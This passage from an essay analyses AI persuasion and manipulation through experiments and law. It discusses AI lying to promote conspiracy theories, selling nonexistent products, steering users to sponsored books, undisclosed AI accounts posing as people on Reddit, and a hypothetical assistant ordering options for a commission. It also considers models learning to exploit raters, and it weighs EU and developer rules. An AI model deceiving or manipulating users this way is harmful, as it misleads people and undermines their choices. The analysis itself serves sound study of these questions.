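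So strong open persuasion can be manipulative in two ways. The persuader may rely on false claims, which count as trickery even if no one intended them to be false, at least on objective versions of the trickery account. Or the claims may be true but arrive faster than the person can weigh them. Someone given a dozen statistics in one reply may give in because she has no time to check them. The comparison with the slower AI doesn't show how often this happened, since people may have agreed with the faster AI either because it gave them more good reasons or because it overwhelmed them.

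One way to find out would be to ask people again after they have had time to reflect. In the earlier experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. People may have forgotten the arguments or come across better ones, so the decline doesn't show that the part of the effect that faded was illegitimate. Here too, a verdict based on later preferences depends on when researchers ask.

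Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the role of truth more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. When allowed to lie, the AI could substantially raise belief in the theories as well as lower it. People rated the AI that promoted the theories as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked them, and came away trusting AI more.

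This result raises a problem for using people's approval afterwards as the standard. If participants had been asked which AI treated them better, they would have favoured the one that was allowed to mislead them. Their approval came from the same conversation that misled them, a circularity that hierarchical accounts of autonomy also face. A later correction reversed the effect, so participants would have judged differently once they were better informed.

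These participants had no settled opinion about the conspiracy, but being undecided doesn't matter here as it does for Ruth, because the conspiracy was either true or false and they presumably wanted to believe the truth. Premise 1 is therefore no defense of the AI that promoted conspiracies, and that AI fails every other standard.

When the researchers told the AI to give only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies, so an accuracy rule would prevent much of the harm in that experiment. The rule would protect the book buyers far less, because outright fabrication was rare in their experiment and a chatbot can describe four good books dully without saying anything false.

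### Not knowing who is speaking

People knew they were dealing with software in all of these experiments except the comparison with human experts. They didn't know in another experiment, which took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there for about four months. The accounts posted 1,783 comments without permission, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The original poster can award a "delta" to a comment that has changed or seriously challenged their view, and the AI accounts received 137 deltas, about one for every thirteen comments.

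A delta is an unusually clear sign of later approval, because the poster asked for counterarguments, read one and publicly said that it had made a difference. Premise 1 gives little reason to object, since challenging people who came to have their views challenged does not lead them away from what they want. If the delta reliably shows what posters judge to be good for them, the comments also meet the first condition of nudge ethics. They were also as easy to ignore as any other comment.

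The experiment has trouble meeting the publicity condition. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) explains that measuring AI's persuasive power is important because malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion. That aim is respectable, but the researchers could not win over the public once people knew about the experiment, and they abandoned the study after the backlash. Many users evidently rejected the process even if they had liked the arguments, so the experiment also does poorly under the historical account of autonomy.

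Whether the accounts were manipulative in their process depends on what they deceived readers about. If an account supported its point with an invented life story, it tricked readers into trusting evidence that didn't exist. If it only gave an argument that would have been equally good from anyone, it misled them about who was speaking but not about the reasons.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI persuaded people more when they believed it was an AI than when they believed it was a person. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was a person, but an AI wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue against whatever opinion the participant had given. People who believed they were talking to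 an AI argued back less. Many thought of an AI's opinion as fixed in its programming, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

If the same is true on Reddit, the Zurich accounts probably changed fewer minds by posing as people than they would have if they had said they were AIs. They would then fail Strudler's condition, because they succeeded despite the deception. But a discussion about exercise is very different from a public debate, and Reddit users who knew that an account was an AI might have refused to read it.

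Tomaino's finding matters more for Ruth. Arguing back is one way people remind themselves of reasons for the other side. If she doesn't bother to tell her assistant what she likes about the small flat, she will have fewer of its advantages in mind when she decides. People usually ask first that a transparent system tell users they are talking to an AI, but telling Ruth this might make the problem worse.

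### Where the standards part

The table lists the verdicts. Under true preference, "no" means that premise 1 rules out manipulation, and "possible" means only that premise 1 doesn't rule it out.

| Influence | True preference | Nudge ethics | Autonomy | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling products that don't exist (Sabour and colleagues) | Possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steering people towards venting (Sabour and colleagues) | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
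| Promoting sponsored books without a label (Salvi and colleagues) | No, apart from false claims | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Promoting sponsored books with a label (Salvi and colleagues) | No, apart from false claims | Depends on what the company must defend | Divided | Yes |
| Eight weeks of covert argument (Velez and colleagues) | Possible, but a tiny effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One open conversation (Velez and colleagues) | Possible | No | No | No, if its claims are honest |
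| Out-arguing human experts (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Possible | No, if its claims are honest | No, if people can weigh the claims | No, if its claims are honest and people can weigh them |
| Promoting conspiracy theories with lies (Costello and colleagues) | Possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Posing as people on Reddit (the Zurich researchers) | No | Yes, since the public defence failed | Yes, if users reject the process | Depends on whether the arguments relied on the pose |

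The true-preference test works best when the facts largely settle whether someone was manipulated. Nobody wants to pay for a product that doesn't exist or to believe a falsehood, so the test can be applied without finding out how a particular person ranks their options. When several options would suit people, a company that steers them toward one passes the test. The chatbot that redirected the most choices in any of these experiments therefore passes, while an honest argument about economic policy remains suspect.

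Nudge ethics gives more plausible verdicts, but almost entirely because it requires a public defence of the influence. The book buyers could easily have picked another title and mostly stood by their choices, and the Reddit users awarded deltas voluntarily, so only this requirement counts against the influence in these cases. People who disagree about how much a company has to defend, such as whether a label is enough, will therefore also disagree about the verdict.

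The experiments pose a problem for the autonomy standard because people who were aware of an influence did not necessarily resist it. Labels made people better at spotting promoted books but not much less likely to choose one, and believing that they were talking to an AI made people easier to persuade. Someone who values autonomy can still insist that people are entitled to know who is influencing them and why. But it would be a mistake to claim that this knowledge protects them, at least when it comes from a label.

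Only the process standard classes both the labelled and unlabelled book chatbots as manipulative while still allowing forceful, honest argument. It was easier to apply in these experiments because the researchers wrote the AI's instructions and knew its aims. Outside the laboratory, a company may not reveal its instructions, and an assistant that learned its habits in training may have no instructions that mention persuasion. Testers would then have to vary which option earns money, as with the commission on the flats.

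The standard also doesn't account for the size of an effect. It puts the chatbot that moved political opinion by one point in the same category as the one that tripled sales of whatever book the software happened to pick. To tell them apart, we have to count how many choices changed and ask how much those choices matter to people. Counting the changes requires a comparison group, but we don't need to know people's true preferences. We can know that persuasion led about a third of readers to take a different book without knowing which readers they were or which book would have been better for any of them.

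## What laws and AI developers' rules count as manipulation

Lawmakers and AI developers have had to write rules about manipulation before philosophers have agreed on a standard. The European Union has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025, and developers publish rules about how their models may influence people. These rules often combine tests of process, autonomy and outcome, sometimes in a single sentence.

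### The EU ban, clause by clause

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act covers both companies that supply an AI system and organisations that use one. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explains how to read it. Apart from the involvement of an AI system, the ban has four parts, and all of them must apply:

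- *Technique:* the system uses techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- *Impairment:* these have the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
- *A different decision:* this causes them to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken".
- *Harm:* the decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

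The clause about techniques is a process test. The Act doesn't define its terms, but the Commission describes manipulative techniques as ones meant to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. They include techniques that people notice but can't resist, so the ban, unlike definitions based on hidden influence, doesn't exclude guilt trips just because people notice them. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice and "misdirection", which draws attention to some content to keep people from noticing the rest. The question about Sunday breakfast resembles misdirection, although the assistant then tells Ruth about the train.

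Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2024), in *Regulating AI*, drew on psychology and behavioural economics to identify three subliminal and five manipulative techniques that AI might use, and proposed revisions to strengthen the ban. Inspectors can check for the techniques on such a list, but an assistant that learns from sales figures may find one that isn't on it.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", the Commission thinks it can apply when no human intended any manipulation, for example if a system picked up manipulative techniques from its training data or learned to exploit the people who rate its answers. The Commission exempts incidental manipulative behaviour if the provider took suitable precautions against harm. A provider would have trouble claiming this exception if its assistant asks about breakfast because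 training rewarded the resulting commissions.

The clause about informed decisions is an autonomy test. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and the possible effects of the AI system on one's own behaviour. Ruth may know everything about both flats without knowing that the order of the questions can decide which one she takes. If that last requirement were read strictly, people would hardly ever make an informed decision with an assistant's help. The word "appreciably" narrows the clause, since the Commission takes it to mean a substantial loss of the ability to make such a decision.

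### What "otherwise" means

A decision that someone would not otherwise have taken is not necessarily one that goes against a true preference. Like Goodin's test, this clause concerns what the person would have decided, so Ruth doesn't lose the law's protection just because she had no ranking of the flats. But it does need a baseline, and the Commission describes that baseline in at least three ways. It refers to decisions people would not have made:

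- "if they were not subjected to the manipulative techniques"
- "if they were not exposed to the interaction with the AI system"
- "if they were fully aware of the influences at play"

These comparisons can give different answers. Suppose Ruth takes the large flat after the breakfast question, but would have taken the small one if the assistant had asked about travelling time first. Without any assistant, she would have used a listings site that put the large flat at the top, and taken that. If she had known about the commission and the effect of the question, she would have taken the large flat anyway. Her decision changes only in the comparison without the technique.

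That comparison fits the Act best, because the article requires the techniques to cause the decision. It is easy to apply to an image flashed on a screen, since one can imagine the same screen without the image. But a conversation has to open with something, so removing the breakfast question means replacing it with another. A sensible replacement is whatever the assistant would have asked if no commission had been at stake. Read this way, the clause is close to the test of moving the commission to the other flat.

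Proving what one person would have done is harder. Suppose 1,000 undecided tenants hear about breakfast first and 620 of them take the large flat, while in a similar group of 1,000 a coin toss decides the opening and 500 take it. The script changed the decision of at least 120 of the 620:

(620 − 500) / 620 ≈ 19%

If the true share is close to that minimum, any one of the 620 would probably have taken the large flat anyway. Asking tenants what they had wanted beforehand can't identify the 120, because the tenants were undecided. The case is easier to prove when the influence is stronger. In the experiment with sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book after talking to the persuading chatbot, compared with 26.8% after talking to the neutral one. Persuasion therefore made the difference for at least about 56% of the people who chose a sponsored book after talking to the persuading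 chatbot.

The Commission borrows from EU consumer law, under which a practice need only be likely to change an average consumer's decision, so it doesn't require proof about each person. Regulators should therefore consider an average member of the group the system affects, though they may look at particular individuals if the manipulation is personalised. The average consumer is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", but the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that such a person can still have cognitive biases.

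The average consumer test isn't statistical, so courts have to judge the typical reaction for themselves. This is difficult when people construct their preferences, since the typical undecided tenant may take either flat. A court could instead ask whether the script made her appreciably more likely to take the large one. Comparing the two groups of tenants would show this, and the Commission has encouraged courts to use behavioural evidence in consumer cases.

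### The harm threshold

The requirement of significant harm is an outcome test, and it excludes most cases like Ruth's. If two flats suit her about equally well, steering her from one to the other is unlikely to harm her much. The argument from constructed preferences implied that undecided people can't be manipulated. The Act avoids that conclusion but still gives them little protection.

The threshold also excludes many cases in which people do have a clear preference. For example, an assistant might steer a million households to an electricity tariff costing each of them £60 more a year, or £60 million in total. The Commission considers the number of people affected, but it also wants the effect on each person to be significant, and £60 a year probably isn't significant for most households.

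The Commission gives examples of manipulative, deceptive and exploitative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. One is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban doesn't apply to it because the discomfort is temporary and the benefits outweigh it. The harm clause therefore helps to determine when manipulation is wrong, or at least when it deserves a heavy penalty, while the other clauses determine what counts as manipulation.

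The Commission thinks authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because a company that violates them can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To protect ordinary business, lawmakers also state in *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage of the Act, that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

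About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had yet announced any enforcement action over the prohibited practices. McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the EU added 38 people in July to monitor AI companies and that it counts harmful manipulation among the systemic risks of AI. Lawmakers have kept the ban on manipulation and extended the list of prohibited practices. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announces a ban from 2 December on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

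The meaning of "otherwise" in the Act is still open, because the European Commission's guidelines aren't binding. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*.

### Why a rough definition may be enough

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 defines manipulation much more broadly, based on whether people are fully aware of an influence and understand it. This definition concerns the process of influence and doesn't mention harm or what the person would otherwise have done, so it easily covers the breakfast script. It may also cover a friend's advice, since nobody fully understands how a conversation affects them. Bengio and colleagues treat the boundary of manipulation as contested, and a broad definition does little damage in a report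 on risks because it doesn't expose anyone to fines.

Legislators have more reason to worry about defining manipulation too broadly. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation, which he understands roughly as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. A law banning all such trickery would be vague and could cover much of ordinary life, so he would start with particular practices, such as hidden fees and subscriptions that are easy to begin but hard to cancel.

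For a law against manipulation, covering the worst practices and letting companies know in advance what is forbidden matter more than classifying every case correctly. Philosophers reject a definition of manipulation if it gives the wrong answer about one odd case, such as a nagging teenager or a nurse who distracts a child. But these cases are unlikely to lead to lawsuits, and legislators can leave doubtful ones to the courts, as they already do with terms like "reasonable care".

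Starting with particular practices also makes it less important to know what people truly prefer, as with sludge. But companies can invent practices that aren't on the list. No legislature is likely to ban asking about breakfast first, and a ban would make little sense, because it's a good question for many tenants. A general right would cover a company that asks it to earn the commission, but courts would then need a standard for identifying what is wrong with doing so.

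### The developers' own rules

AI developers can regulate influence that causes no significant harm, because breaking their rules usually leads to retraining a model and not to a fine of 7% of turnover. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its AI model Claude, and is the final authority on that subject within the company. One clause limits what *operators*, the businesses that build products on Claude, can make it do to their own users. As *Claude’s Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* reproduces it, the clause rules out:

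- deception that might do users "real harm", or to which they would object
- psychological manipulation of users "against their own interests", for example through false urgency, threats, dishonest persuasion or playing on their emotions

The clause mixes several standards. "Real harm" and "against their own interests" are outcome tests. Whether users would object is close to Christman's account of autonomy, on which a desire isn't a person's own if she would reject how she came to have it. The examples of manipulation, such as false urgency, describe processes. If an operator used false urgency to get Ruth into a flat that suited her, that would match an example but arguably wouldn't be against her interests. Claude would still have grounds to refuse, because Ruth would presumably object to the lie.

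The clause sets a minimum for operators, and Anthropic expects more of Claude itself. Under another passage of the constitution, Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. This standard applies to how Claude persuades someone, whatever that person ends up believing or wanting. Anthropic also generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, which it thinks make most sense where errors would be very serious or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Judgement can adapt to a case like Ruth's, but it is harder than a rule for outsiders to predict or check.

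In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the spec around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This autonomy standard goes further than a ban on interference because the model should also leave people better able to decide.

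The Spec also addresses the idea of a true preference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because the model would be substituting its own judgement for the person's. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. For example, the model can tell someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it later. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made.

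OpenAI therefore uses something like purified preferences to prompt conversation, not as a baseline. The assistant only has to raise considerations and let Ruth decide, which avoids much of the difficulty of working out what she would choose without errors. But this doesn't settle which consideration to raise first, and the order determines Ruth's choice. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Choices between closely matched options are among those difficult cases.

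### One assistant under two rules

Suppose an assistant shows Ruth the two flats in a list, with the large one first because the company earns a commission on it. Everything in the list is true. Ruth assumes the order reflects what she told the assistant, and she takes the large flat.

The EU ban wouldn't apply to the company, because taking one of two flats that she likes equally doesn't cause Ruth significant harm. The order of the flats might still count as the kind of technique the ban covers if the company chose it because tenants tend to favour whatever comes first. An authority could also show with a large enough test that the order changes some tenants' decisions. The company would have a stronger argument that the order doesn't impair Ruth's ability to decide, because she can read both entries and compare them.

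Anthropic's clause for operators gives a less certain result. The order doesn't work against Ruth's interests, so it isn't manipulation in the clause's terms. It might be deception, however. If the assistant lets her believe that the order reflects her needs, it misleads her without a false statement, and she may well object when she finds out. The verdict then depends on what she would object to, and an easy-going tenant gets less protection than a strict one. The table compares the list with some variations:

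| What the assistant does | EU ban on manipulation | Anthropic's clause for operators |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the large flat first and doesn't mention the commission | Doesn't apply, without significant harm | Forbids it if the order misleads Ruth and she would object |
| Lists it first and clearly explains why | Doesn't apply | Allows it |
| Invents three rival applicants for a flat that suits her | Probably doesn't apply, without significant harm | Forbids it, since she would object to the lie |
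| Invents three rival applicants for a flat that will put her deep in debt | Probably applies | Forbids it |

The instruction that Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses could change the result when the commission is disclosed. If the assistant still puts the large flat first because people favour whatever comes first, explaining the commission doesn't remove the bias the company is relying on. But any list has to start with something, so this objection would have to be about why the assistant chose that order.

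Other EU law can apply to the undisclosed commission whether or not it counts as manipulation. Consumer law doesn't require significant harm, and even accurate information can be misleading under it if a company presents the information in a way that distorts people's decisions. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also bans showing consumers search results without clearly disclosing any payment for a higher ranking. If the assistant's list counts as search results and the commission counts as payment for its order, the company has broken that rule, whichever flat Ruth would otherwise have taken. Sunstein would start with narrow prohibitions like this one. An inspector needs to find out whether the commission affected the order of the list and whether the assistant disclosed this to Ruth.
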